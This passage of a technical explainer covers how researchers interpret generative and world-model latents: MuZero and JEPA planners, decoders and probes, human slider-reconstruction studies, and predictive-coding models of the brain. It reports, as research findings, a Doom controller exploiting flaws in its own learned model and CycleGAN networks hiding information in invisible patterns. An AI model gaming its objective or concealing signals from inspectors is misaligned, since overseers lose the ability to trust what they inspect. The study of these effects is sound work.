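In the Doom game, the controller trained inside the model's own predictions and found ways to exploit them. Early versions moved so that the imagined monsters never fired, or so that fireballs faded as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller had access to all of the recurrent network's memory, which a human player would never see. When they sampled the predictions at a temperature of 0.1, the trained controller survived 2,086 steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, where a player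 moving at random survived 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it survived 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one. The decoded predictions would show a player doing well, but only a run in the real game shows whether what the controller learned is useful.

### Systems that plan without drawing

Some systems learn a model of their environment without a decoder. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games this way. One network turns the current position into a hidden state. A second produces the next hidden state from the current one and a possible move, which lets the system search through imagined moves. A third predicts the best move and the expected result from each hidden state. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained all three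 only to predict moves, results and rewards. They write that the hidden state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it".

We can map such a model's hidden states without decoding them. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) did this for a simple control task and found that states lay close together when the system could easily move from one to the other. Nearby states also tended to have similar expected results.

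Other researchers add a decoder. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained one together with MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (where the first player to get five stones in a row wins), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Training them together pushes the hidden states to keep information about the picture that an ordinary MuZero might discard, but it had no consistent effect on how well the system played. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had also found that performance stayed about the same with a reconstruction loss, although the model's predictions became more accurate.

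There were several mismatches between the decoded pictures and the system's play. In Breakout, the decoder could not draw the ball, yet the system averaged about 359 points, against 383 without a decoder. The system chooses every move from the hidden state, and hitting the ball depends on some information about where it is, so the state must contain useful information that the picture lacks. That information need not be the ball's position. A state that encoded only "move left now" would be enough to choose the next move, and no decoder could recover the ball from it. But the state might also encode the position, and the decoder might have ignored it because the ball covers only a few pixels.

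The road tiles missing from the VAE's pictures are probably missing from its latents too, because the KL penalty discourages a VAE trained only on reconstruction from encoding information that its decoder doesn't use. MuZero's hidden states, however, contain what helps it play, so a feature's absence from the decoder's pictures is weak evidence that the states lack it.

Changing the weight on the decoder's loss made the difference clearer. In Breakout, with an added loss that keeps predicted hidden states close to the encoded ones, decoder-loss weights of 1, 15, 25 and 35 gave scores of 384, 382, 359 and 359. The decoded frames were mostly wrong at weights of 1 and 15 and much better at 25 and 35, so judging the systems by their frames would have favored the two that scored slightly lower.

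Blurry pictures can also come from states that the system handles well. MuZero's search sometimes continues past the end of a game because it has no access to the rules. In Gomoku, the decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry, but the predicted results stayed accurate for about 10 moves after the game had ended. In one example, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the prediction still favoured Black.

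Guei and colleagues also found that the hidden states became less accurate the further ahead the system imagined. The search tolerates this partly because it averages the predicted results of many positions. In Go, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, playing strength fell once the search ran to thousands of imagined positions.

### Decoders fitted afterwards

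A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) also learns without a decoder. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor estimates the embedding of the next observation given an action. Training reduces the difference between the predicted embedding and the encoder's embedding of the actual next observation. An extra loss term stops the encoder from giving every observation the same embedding. To plan, the system predicts the embeddings that different actions would lead to and picks the actions whose predictions are closest to the embedding of a goal image. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) describes a robot planner of this kind, in which "nothing is reconstructed".

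Researchers often fit a decoder to the finished embeddings to produce images for people to look at. *H-JEPA* (2026) and *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) both say that their image decoders are for visualization only, and neither uses them to train the model. In such systems the images cannot influence the planner, and the embeddings have not been trained to be easy to decode into images.

The decoded picture depends on the decoder's training as well as on the embedding. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) shows the same held-out frame decoded at several points in the decoder's training. The pictures became more accurate as training continued, although the embeddings stayed fixed. Stopping early would have made the embedding look as if it contained less information.

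The loss used to train the decoder also affects what it draws. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) fitted one decoder to robot recordings with an L₁ loss, the sum of absolute errors, and another to a simulated block-pushing task with an L₂ loss, the sum of squared errors. With an L₂ loss, the best picture is the average of all the frames consistent with the embedding, like a VAE's mean picture. With an L₁ loss, it is the median of each pixel across those frames. Suppose an embedding leaves a 30% chance of a cup on the table. The L₂ decoder should draw the cup at 30% strength, and the L₁ decoder should draw no cup. At 60%, the L₁ decoder should draw a solid cup, so a sharp object in its picture doesn't mean that the embedding determines whether the object is there.

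The decoder can also draw things that the embedding doesn't contain. If every training frame has the same grey wall, the decoder learns to draw a grey wall whatever the embedding, because its weights can store the wall. One check is to train a second decoder of the same design on embeddings that have been shuffled among the frames. Its inputs then contain no information about the frame, so an L₂ decoder will learn to draw the average training frame. Anything that appears in both decoders' pictures may come from the dataset rather than the embedding. A more direct check is to repaint the wall green in a test frame and re-encode the frame. If the embedding doesn't change, it contains no information about the wall's colour.

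*H-JEPA* also trains probes to predict quantities such as a cube's position from the embeddings at each level. It reports that the higher level retains information that changes slowly and discards information that changes quickly. A probe can find information that a decoder leaves out because it covers too few pixels. But like a decoder, a probe shows only that the information can be recovered.

Information that a decoder draws perfectly can have no effect on a planner's choice. Suppose an embedding has one number for a block's position and one for the wall's colour, and the planner minimises the squared distance to the goal's embedding. The wall's colour differs from the goal's by 3, and no action can change it. Plan A leaves the block 0.2 from its goal position and plan B leaves it 0.5 away. The colour adds 9 to the squared distance for both plans, so it doesn't affect the planner's choice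 of plan A.

| Plan | Squared distance from position | Squared distance from colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 9 | 9.04 |
| B | 0.25 | 9 | 9.25 |

The colour makes up almost all of the distance, but it adds the same amount to both plans, so the planner chooses A whatever the colour is. A feature affects the choice only if it changes which plan is closest. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues more generally that an embedding that predicts the future well may still be badly organised for planning.

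Two planners can behave very differently even when they use the same embeddings. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned controller with a standard search method on the block-pushing task, using the same frozen encoder and predictor for both. When each planned again after every block of five actions, the learned controller succeeded in 94% of 50 trials and the search method in 34%. When each carried out its whole plan before planning again, the success rates were 88% and 90%, respectively. Decoding the embeddings would give the same pictures for both planners, so it could not explain the difference.

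They also found a fault that could be easy to miss in pictures of the imagined future. An earlier version of the controller had learned to reach the goal at the end of its five-block plan, even when the goal was one block away. Because it replanned after each block, the deadline kept moving, and the controller could keep approaching the goal without arriving. A picture of the plan's last step would probably show the goal reached. The researchers found the problem by plotting the predicted distance to the goal at each step, which is the quantity the controller was trained to reduce.

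To test whether a planner like this uses a feature, such as the angle of the block, an investigator can use a simulator to render two scenes that differ only in that feature, then subtract one scene's embedding from the other's. The investigator adds the difference to the embedding of a new scene, lets the planner choose its actions, and compares the result with what the planner does after a random change of the same length to the embedding. If the planner turns the block to correct an angle that hasn't really changed, it uses the angle.

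The added difference should be small enough to keep the embedding close to those that normally occur in the system. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model becomes unreliable for ways of playing unlike those in its training data, and that MuZero's learned preference for certain moves keeps the search where the model is more accurate. A large intervention can push a planner into situations where its model is less accurate, and odd behaviour there would be weak evidence of what the latent normally does.

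## Testing what people learn from the samples

The tests described so far check the model, but not what a person learns from its samples. Someone who looks at a row of pictures may come away with a description such as "this latent sets the slant", feel sure of it, and still be unable to use it. A better test than their confidence is whether the description helps them do something with the model, such as predict a picture they have not seen.

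### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of testing what people learn from the samples. They began with data whose factors they knew. Each 64 × 64 picture in dSprites contains one shape, which varies in type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Each example in Sinelines, which they made for the study, is a series of 64 numbers that traces a straight line plus a sine wave.

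They prepared three models with five latents for each dataset. The ground-truth model's latents were the true factors. A VAE separated some factors and mixed others. A plain autoencoder, which has no KL penalty, mixed them heavily.

In the reconstruction task, a participant sees a picture that the model generated from one set of latents and a target that it generated from another. Each latent has a slider, and moving it changes the picture immediately. A number shows how closely the picture agrees with the target, and the participant tries to reach 90%. After 30 seconds of active effort, they may skip to the next target.

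In the guessing task, a participant sees a picture and says whether one latent is low, medium or high in it. To help, the screen shows either traversals of that latent or eight example pictures at each of the three levels.

The researchers recruited 90 online workers, 15 for each combination of dataset and task, counting the two versions of the guessing task separately. Each worker used all three models. The table shows the share of targets that workers rebuilt and the share of guesses that were right. Random guessing would be right 0.33 of the time.

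| Model | Rebuilt, dSprites | Rebuilt, Sinelines | Guessed from examples, dSprites | Guessed from examples, Sinelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| VAE | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests across their experiments, so they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00011. In the reconstruction task, the ground-truth model and the plain autoencoder differed significantly on both datasets. The VAE came in between but did not differ significantly from either. No difference between models was significant in either version of the guessing task, and on Sinelines people guessed best with the plain autoencoder, the least interpretable of the three.

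Before the main study, three students did the tasks while thinking aloud. One worked out all five latents of the ground-truth dSprites model during the first question. With the VAE, the same student noticed that two sliders moved the shape diagonally. VAE training does little to prevent latents from mixing horizontal and vertical position in this way.

### Why the guessing scores misled

People could do the guessing task by finding the example that looked most like the picture in front of them, without understanding the latent. One student described "blind trust" in visual matching. With the plain autoencoder on Sinelines, the examples at the high and low ends varied so little that matching was sometimes trivial. The score of 0.81 therefore partly reflects how alike the examples were.

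Symmetry lowered the scores of the ground-truth model. The shapes in dSprites are squares, ellipses and hearts. Low values of the rotation latent are near zero and high values are near a full turn, so the pictures look almost the same. Medium values are near a half turn, which also leaves squares and ellipses looking unchanged. Someone who understood the latent perfectly but couldn't see small tilts would be right a third of the time for squares and ellipses and two thirds of the time for hearts, or about 44% overall. In the study, accuracy was close to 100% for factors such as shape, size and slope, but near 33% for some others, especially rotation and phase.

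The layout of the pictures mattered too. People read vertical position from a traversal almost perfectly but struggled with horizontal position, because the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures. Printing the horizontal traversal as a column would probably help.

Participants rated their own confidence and understanding almost the same for all three models, so asking people whether a latent makes sense to them would not have revealed the problem either.

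These results are evidence against tests that people can pass by matching pictures, but they don't show that every test of a single latent fails. Ross and colleagues deliberately left out of the guessing task some features they thought a good test needs, such as continuous feedback. With 15 people per condition and such a strict threshold, the study could also have missed moderate differences.

### Handwritten digits

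Nobody knows the true factors behind handwritten digits, so the researchers compared types of model that specialists expect to differ in interpretability. They recruited 105 more workers, 15 for each of seven models. Each worker tried to rebuild seven digits, this time to 75% agreement.

InfoGAN is a generator trained against a network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Its training also rewards it for making some latents easy to recover from the picture. The semi-supervised model is a β-TCVAE that receives the digit's label during training, so it has a separate control for choosing the digit. People rated difficulty from 1 to 7.

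| Model | Latents | Share of digits rebuilt | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.73 | 3.4 |
| Plain autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 5.3 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 0.71 | 4.4 |

The difference in completion between the semi-supervised model and the plain autoencoder, with five latents each, had a p-value of 0.0006, which is above the corrected significance threshold. The difference in total mismatch with the target over the time people spent trying was significant after correction.

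The table probably understates how badly people did with the plain autoencoder, because Ross and colleagues left out anyone who rebuilt none of the seven digits. They kept 88% of the people who tried the semi-supervised model with ten latents, but only 42% of those who tried the plain autoencoder with ten. Counting the excluded people as zeros would lower the completion rates to about 0.62 for the semi-supervised model and 0.15 for the plain autoencoder.

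Some of the semi-supervised model's advantage must come from the digit control. Someone trying to match a 7 can select that digit directly, which gets them much of the way to the target. The researchers had supplied the meaning of that control through the labels, so the model's success is weaker evidence that people can work out what unlabelled latents mean.

Ten students also tried three of these models while thinking aloud. When they understood the sliders, they knew which one to move and in which direction. Otherwise, they moved one slider until the agreement number stopped rising, then went on to another. One student said this took so little thought that they could "hold a conversation" at the same time. A person can sometimes rebuild a target without learning anything about the latents. Investigators using this task should therefore record how people moved the sliders as well as whether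 they succeeded.

The students could also type a label beside each slider. For one latent of the semi-supervised model, all five labels described turning or slanting. For another, the labels ranged from "up" and "Widthish" to "paint white". In the models with ten latents, several students marked the same sliders "nothing" or "ignore", and these latents had little effect on the picture. So people can spot an unused latent by moving its slider, at least in a small model.

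All of this evidence comes from simple pictures and curves, models with five or ten latents, and small groups. The results also depend on how the task measures agreement. Eight of the ten students said the agreement score didn't match their own sense of how similar two digits looked.

### Realistic faces and animals

Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022), in *GANSlider*, gave 138 people a similar task, using a generator of realistic faces. They left out the agreement number because Ross's participants had sometimes relied on it alone. Each person worked with between one and ten sliders. Half of the tasks used plain sliders, and in the other half each slider had five preview pictures showing what moving it would do, in effect a traversal that updated as the person worked.

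People made fewer unnecessary movements with the previews, but they didn't rebuild the target significantly more accurately or quickly. Of the 51 people who commented on how easy the sliders were to interpret, 37% preferred the previews and 8% preferred the plain sliders. Each additional slider increased the number of actions by about 19%, and Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five at once.

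*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared that preview interface with a new one whose controls describe variation only among similar images. Fifteen students rebuilt pictures of wild animals using eight controls. Their accuracy was about the same with both interfaces, but the new one took more time and actions. With both, the students found it slightly unclear which features each control changed, especially when one control changed several, and some asked for labels.

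People also disagree about what kind of thing an image dimension encodes. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), raters looked at images sorted by how strongly they expressed a dimension and labelled the dimension semantic, visual, both or neither. On average, a rater agreed with the majority 65% of the time. When the researchers split the raters into random halves, the two halves chose the same majority label in 57% of splits. One person's label is therefore weak evidence for a claim about a latent.

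Other recent user studies measure how people judge generated images, which doesn't show whether they understand what a model's latents do. In *SliderSpace* (2025), online workers compared grids of generated images for diversity, usefulness and creativity. In *LCIP* (2026), people sorted ten real and ten generated animal pictures and were right only 39.67% of the time, which is below chance. Some mistook ordinary flaws in real photographs for signs that the pictures were generated.

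### Scoring a label against chance

These studies suggest a simple way to test a label. As with the steering predictions, the investigator writes the label down before generating any new pictures. The label should give a direction and state what stays the same, for example "higher values slant the digit to the right, and its thickness doesn't change". The investigator then generates pictures from starting points that weren't used to choose the label, keeping the latent within the range that real images cover. A second person reads the label and predicts which pictures have the higher latent value. They don't see the original traversal, so they can't match the new pictures to it.

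*EEGFaceSem* (2026) describes a good way to present the pictures. The researchers generated two faces from the same latents with one attribute switched, placed them side by side in random order, and asked an annotator which face showed the attribute more clearly, with "same" as a third option. A second, independent annotator repeated 480 of the judgements, and the two annotators' answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

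Suppose the second person judges 20 pairs of digits using the slant label and gets 15 right. Guessing would get 10 right on average, and 15 or more 2.1% of the time. A score of 14 would be weaker evidence, since guessing gets 14 or more right 5.8% of the time. Even with 15 right, the 95% confidence interval for the person's true accuracy runs from 51% to 91%, so it would take more pairs to tell whether the label is very useful or hardly useful at all.

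The pass mark should rise with the number of latents tested. If an investigator tests ten meaningless labels with a pass mark of 15 out of 20, the chance that at least one passes is 19%. Raising the pass mark to 17 reduces this to 1.3%.

Besides comparing scores with chance, it helps to give a third person a label written for a different latent. This shows how much of the score comes from the label's words. If slanted digits in this model also tend to look thinner, a person with the wrong label, "thickness", could score well above 10.

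A test with pairs can still pass a label that is only partly right. Take the rotated disc model from earlier, in which raising u makes the disc grow and move right. Someone with the label "size" would choose the larger disc in each pair and score 20 out of 20. To catch this, the investigator can show the disc at u = 0, with a radius of 10 and its centre at 32, and ask which of four pictures results from raising u to 2:

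- radius 12.8, centre 39.1
- radius 12.8, centre 32
- radius 10, centre 39.1
- radius 7.2, centre 39.1

The correct answer is the disc that has both grown and moved. Someone who believed that u encodes size alone would always choose the disc that has only grown and would score 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The label may also fail on real images, because the inputs that activate a latent can differ from the pictures it generates. In the two-pixel model, the samples suggest the label "left pixel" for z₁. If the second person had to say which of two ordinary pictures from that model the encoder gives the higher z₁, choosing the one with the brighter left pixel would be right about 77% of the time. Choosing the one with the greater contrast, left minus right, would be right about 97% of the time. An investigator who wants a label to describe both what a latent generates and what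 activates it has to test the label on both the latent's samples and ordinary pictures.

Studies should also compare generated images with a simpler form of explanation. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to identify which attributes of an image a classifier relied on. In the baseline, people compared various images with the classifier's predictions. Generated counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the prediction, did about as well as the baseline overall, though they helped people identify some attributes more accurately. Concept-based explanations did worse than the baseline. For a latent, the equivalent baseline is a set of real images, each shown with the value the encoder assigns to it.

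A language model can write the labels, but its labels need the same test. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives a traversal to a model that accepts images and asks it several times to describe the pattern of change. It keeps the description most similar to the others, or returns "No clear explanation" if the descriptions differ too much. This filters out latents with no visible pattern, but consistent answers can still be wrong. For the disc latent u, the language model might well answer "the object is coming closer" every time.

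### Signals that no viewer can see

Even a perfect label describes only what people can see in a picture, but networks can respond to differences too faint for anyone to notice. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this in a system that translates between aerial photographs and street maps. One network turns photographs into maps, and another turns maps into photographs. The networks are trained to produce realistic maps and photographs, and to recover a photograph from the map made from it.

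One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed that area as solid grey, but the photograph rebuilt from the map had every dot in place. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map can't contain enough information to rebuild the original. The network that made the map had learned to store the missing details in it as a faint, fine-grained pattern, and the network that rebuilt the photograph had learned to read them.

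The researchers tested this by adding noise to the maps. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 did almost as much damage to the rebuilt photograph as stronger noise. Noise that varied more smoothly across the map had little effect. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. The researchers could also make the second network produce any photograph they chose by adding an invisible pattern to almost any map.

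A network can detect a pattern that people can't see. Suppose a 64 × 64 picture has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A latent adds 0.01 to alternate pixels, as on a chessboard, and subtracts 0.01 from the rest. The pattern is ten times weaker than the noise. But if a network adds up the pixels in the first group and subtracts those in the second, the pattern contributes 41 to the total, while the noise contributes a standard deviation of only 6.4, so the network would practically never get the sign of the latent wrong. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels would remove the pattern completely.

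Hidden signals can mislead an investigator even when the round trip succeeds. The encoder may recover a latent accurately from a pattern that nobody can see, without using the visible change in the traversal. If the traversal shows no visible change, the investigator may wrongly conclude that the decoder ignores the latent.

The risk is greatest when training rewards a generator for making its output easy to decode, as it does in this translator and in InfoGAN. Training an ordinary VAE rewards the decoder only for matching real images. The round-trip terms that Cemgil and colleagues added treat the decoder as fixed, so they don't train it to hide information either.

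Increasing the contrast within small regions of an image can reveal a hidden pattern. When Chu and colleagues did this to a generated map and a real one, only the generated map showed an extra fine-grained signal. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) reports that the same technique revealed the same effect in generated microscope images of cell nuclei.

The investigator can also run the label test on the encoder. If the second person gets 10 of 20 pairs right and the encoder gets all 20, the encoder is using something that the label leaves out. To help identify it, the investigator can blur the pictures slightly and encode them again. If the encoder's score falls to about 10 while the pictures look the same to a person, the encoder was relying on fine detail. That detail may be a hidden signal or a real texture that the label missed, and comparing it with the fine detail in real images can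 help tell which.

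## Predictive-coding models, brains and concepts with no picture

Most of the models described so far use one set of connections to generate data and another to recognise it. A predictive-coding network uses its generative connections for both, so it makes top-down predictions whenever it processes an input. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed in 1999 that the visual cortex works this way, which raises the question of whether sampling could also reveal what the brain's latents encode.

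### Predictions down, errors up

Each layer of the network predicts the activity of the layer below, and the bottom layer holds the input. Oliviers, Bogacz and Meulemans (2024), in *Learning probability distributions of sensory inputs with Monte Carlo predictive coding*, describe two kinds of neuron. Value neurons hold the latents, and error neurons hold the difference between each value and the prediction from above:

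ε_l = x_l − W_l · f(x_{l+1})

Here x_l is the activity of layer l, W_l holds the generative weights down to that layer, and f is a fixed function. The errors travel up and change the latents until the sum of the squared errors stops falling. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error below it times the activity above it.

A simple example network has one latent and one sensory neuron, with a weight of 2, a prior mean of 0.5 for the latent, and every variance equal to 1. The latent starts at 0.5, which predicts 1, so an input of 3 leaves an error of 2. That error raises the latent, while the prior pulls it back more strongly the further it moves from 0.5. It settles at 1.3, which is the exact posterior mean. The prediction is then 2.6, and the remaining error of 0.4, multiplied by the weight, balances the 0.8 by which the latent exceeds its prior mean.

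In the two-pixel model, the same process would settle at the exact posterior means, 0.84 and 0.08 for the picture (1, 0). Both latents respond to the same errors, so once one accounts for a bright pixel, less error remains to raise the other. The network therefore explains away without a trained encoder, but it needs many steps for every input. *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) describes a hybrid in which another network supplies the starting values.

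### Where the down-pass starts

*Hybrid predictive coding* explains that each layer in a hierarchy gets its prior mean from the layer above. The top layer has nothing above it, so it needs its own prior. To generate an image, the investigator draws a state for the top layer, then draws each lower layer from a normal distribution centred on the prediction from above.

A poor prior can be hard to detect from recognition alone. In the network with one latent, changing the prior mean from 0.5 to 0 moves the inferred latent only from 1.3 to 1.2 when the input is 3, but it moves the average generated value from 1 to 0.

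Ororbia and Kifer (2022), in *The neural coding framework for learning generative models*, found that the top layer's activity did not follow a normal distribution after training. They recorded the top state for every training image, fitted a mixture of 75 normal distributions to these states, and used the mixture as the prior. Sampling from one broad normal distribution instead could produce many states between the clusters that real images occupy, as with the half-transparent glasses described earlier.

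They compared their networks with models trained by backpropagation, the standard method, which sends errors from the output back through the whole network. All the models had about the same number of connections and used a fitted mixture as their prior. The table shows their best predictive-coding network on handwritten digits (MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and object outlines (Caltech). A log-probability of test images closer to zero is better, as is a lower reconstruction error.

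| Dataset | Log-probability, predictive coding | Log-probability, VAE | Log-probability, adversarial autoencoder | Reconstruction error, predictive coding | Reconstruction error, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −97.3 | −100.1 | −94.4 | 44.9 | 75.5 |
| KMNIST | −219.8 | −218.7 | −216.8 | 128.4 | 199.4 |
| Fashion MNIST | −130.0 | −127.6 | −130.9 | 90.1 | 121.6 |
| Caltech | −40.8 | −44.1 | −40.7 | 26.8 | 38.4 |

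The network reconstructed images much better than the VAE, but the two performed similarly as generators. Ororbia and Kifer also found that the autoencoders matched the class frequencies better, so free samples from the predictive-coding networks are a less reliable guide to how common each kind of image is.

They sample the top state at random but pass only the mean prediction through each layer below, to reduce variance. This is the same as setting the temperature of the lower levels to zero. It matters for interpreting the top latents because the top layer then accounts for all the variance in the samples, whatever the network has learned.

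Clamping also takes more care with a mixture prior, because the top latents are no longer independent. To hold one latent at 2, the investigator should pick one of the 75 components, weighting each by how probable it makes that value, and then draw the other latents from that component's distribution given the clamped value. Keeping the other latents at their previous values could produce a combination that no real image has.

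### Adding noise so that the network can sample

Ordinary predictive coding can learn a bad generative model even when recognition works well. Oliviers and colleagues show this with data that have a mean of 1 and a variance of 5. A network with one latent can match the data exactly with a weight of 2 and a prior mean of 0.5, because the variance of its outputs is the squared weight plus 1. But during training the weight keeps growing, which increases the variance of the outputs.

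This happens because training uses only the most probable value of the latent. With a larger weight, the latent can move less to explain any input, so every error shrinks. At a weight of 2, half the sum of the squared errors averages 0.5. At a weight of 10, with the prior mean adjusted to keep the average output at 1, it falls to about 0.025, although the outputs now have a variance of 101. A correct objective would also penalize the model for spreading its probability so widely.

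Monte Carlo predictive coding adds random noise to every update of the latents, so their activity keeps fluctuating. Over time, it visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability. In the earlier example, the latent would fluctuate around 1.3 with a variance of 0.2. The weights learn from these fluctuating values, so training no longer pushes them to grow. If the sensory neurons are also free to change, the whole network samples from its generative model.

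Oliviers and colleagues trained networks with three latent layers on MNIST and compared them with a model of the same structure trained with backpropagation. Lower values are better in every column.

| Training method | FID of generated digits | Negative log-probability of test digits | Error in filling in masked digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictive coding | 115.2 | 168.9 | 0.087 |
| Monte Carlo predictive coding | 60.6 | 144.6 | 0.083 |
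| Backpropagation | 45.4 | 126.0 | 0.120 |

Ordinary predictive coding filled in masked digits almost as well as the Monte Carlo version but generated much worse ones, so completing images well is weak evidence that a model's free samples will be good. The sampling procedures also differed, since the Monte Carlo samples came from the network's continuing activity and the ordinary model's came from down-passes. The Monte Carlo network's activity changes slowly, so the researchers showed images taken 3,000 steps apart. They expect larger networks to need even longer runs, so a stuck chain is as much a concern here as in a Boltzmann machine.

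They also made a picture for each latent neuron by setting it to a high value, setting the rest of its layer to zero and passing the result down through the network. The 128 neurons in the lowest latent layer produced pictures of low-level features, the 128 in the middle layer produced digits in various orientations and styles, and the 20 in the top layer produced digits from most of the ten classes. They conclude that the network learns more abstract features towards the top.

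The pictures support that conclusion for the layers as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about single neurons. In a typical sample, all 20 top neurons differ from their average, so a state with 19 of them at zero is unusual. If a feature of the digit depends equally on all 20, each neuron accounts for only 5% of the feature's variance. Clamping one neuron and drawing the other 19 from the prior would show whether the digit it produces alone still appears.

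Later work has improved the samples. *Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025) tests a network that makes predictions in both directions. On MNIST it reached an FID of 44.4, compared with 140.5 for a pair of separate predictive-coding networks, one for each direction, and 99.1 for a similar pair trained by backpropagation. The pairs generated images by adjusting the pixels until both networks' energies were as low as those of the best-fitting tenth of test images. The backpropagation pair's images looked like noisy class averages. This pixel search resembles activation maximization more than sampling, so it reveals little about how much the images of a class vary. The scores also cannot be compared directly with those of Oliviers and colleagues, who used different networks.

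*PotentialEP* (2026) trains generative models of small colour photographs without backpropagation, using a predictive-coding formulation. In this formulation, predictions run from the image to a single output number, and some parts of the network also receive input from distant parts, so there is no top layer of latents to sample or clamp. A predictive-coding network therefore doesn't always have a top-down pass to examine.

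### What a network generates when it loses its input

Some people who lose their sight to eye disease have vivid hallucinations of objects, people or whole scenes, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. Their minds are otherwise healthy, and they generally know that what they see is not real. In *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013) modelled the condition with a deep Boltzmann machine, which has several layers of latents and two-way connections throughout. They used down-passes to find out what the machine's internal states represented at each moment.

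They trained one machine on simple shapes and another on MNIST digits, each with three latent layers. To decode a layer, they copied its state into a second machine with the same parameters and made one top-down pass without random draws. Units normally receive input from the layers above and below, so they doubled the weights to make up for the missing input from below. They decoded each layer separately, producing one picture per layer.

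To imitate blindness, the researchers fixed the input at a blank image. Activity fell in every layer, and the decoded pictures were blank too. They then let each unit adjust its excitability, as real neurons do over hours or days, by changing its bias in proportion to the gap between its usual and current activity. The decoded pictures stayed blank for a while, then recognisable shapes and digits abruptly appeared, and activity recovered faster from that point. Some patients who lose their sight suddenly also have a delay before hallucinations begin.

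The argument depended on the decoded pictures, because a plot of activity alone could not have ruled out that activity had returned to normal through meaningless firing. Reichert and colleagues scored the pictures by comparing them with the training shapes or by running a digit classifier on them, and many scored highly.

Other experiments showed what the hallucinations depended on.

- When the researchers blanked only the top half of the image, the machine hallucinated shapes in that half, and mostly small ones. Every large shape it hallucinated was a downward-pointing triangle, the only large shape that mostly fitted there.
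- Fixing the input at one unchanging picture also led to hallucinations, because the units that the picture did not activate became more excitable.
- Machines without the top layer failed to learn a generative model and did not hallucinate shapes.
- Disabling the lowest latent layer permanently did not prevent hallucinations from developing, but suppressing it temporarily stopped ones that were already under way.

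The same adaptation helped when the input was only damaged. When the researchers set 65% of the pixels to black, the machine's states became almost useless for classifying the images, but adaptation brought classification accuracy close to its original level.

If the copied parameters include the biases that adaptation raised, the decoder might produce shapes more readily than before. As a control, decoding a state with every unit off would show how much of each picture comes from the biases alone.

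The machine's images are very simple, and Reichert and colleagues present the model as a qualitative account. A later review, *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders*, also attributes complex hallucinations in the syndrome to heavier reliance on prior beliefs when the input is poor. It suggests that patients recognise them as unreal because the damage spares the higher regions that distinguish internal from external information.

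### Reading real neurons with a borrowed generator

Nobody can copy the state of a living cortex into a decoder that shares its connections, so Reichert and colleagues' method has no direct equivalent in animals. Researchers can still compare spontaneous activity with activity that images evoke. If a brain has a good model of its surroundings, its spontaneous activity should resemble its responses to natural scenes, averaged over many scenes. Berkes and colleagues found that this resemblance grew as ferrets developed, while the resemblance to responses to stripes or random noise did not. Monte Carlo predictive coding reproduces this trend, with digits in place of natural scenes. The comparison suggests that the cortex samples from a model, but it doesn't show what any neuron represents.

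In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) compare a predictive-coding model with the human ventral visual stream, the pathway that recognises objects. They report that the model's activity matches the stream's as well as or better than that of established vision models, and that its top-down predictions contain brain-aligned information that its bottom-up features lack. This supports the idea that top-down signals matter in the cortex, though the study compares activity and produces no pictures of what those signals represent.

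To get pictures, researchers use a generator that was trained on something else. Carlos Ponce and colleagues did this for neurons in monkeys in a 2019 paper in *Cell*. A computer starts with a set of input vectors for the generator and shows the monkey the resulting images. It keeps the vectors whose images made the neuron fire most, recombines and alters them, and shows the next set. After many rounds, the images make the neuron fire strongly. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the method systematically on the units of artificial networks, where they could run far more trials than in an animal.

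This is activation maximization with a living neuron, so the evolved image shows what turns the neuron on. It doesn't show what the cortex would generate if the neuron were active, because a different network performs the down-pass.

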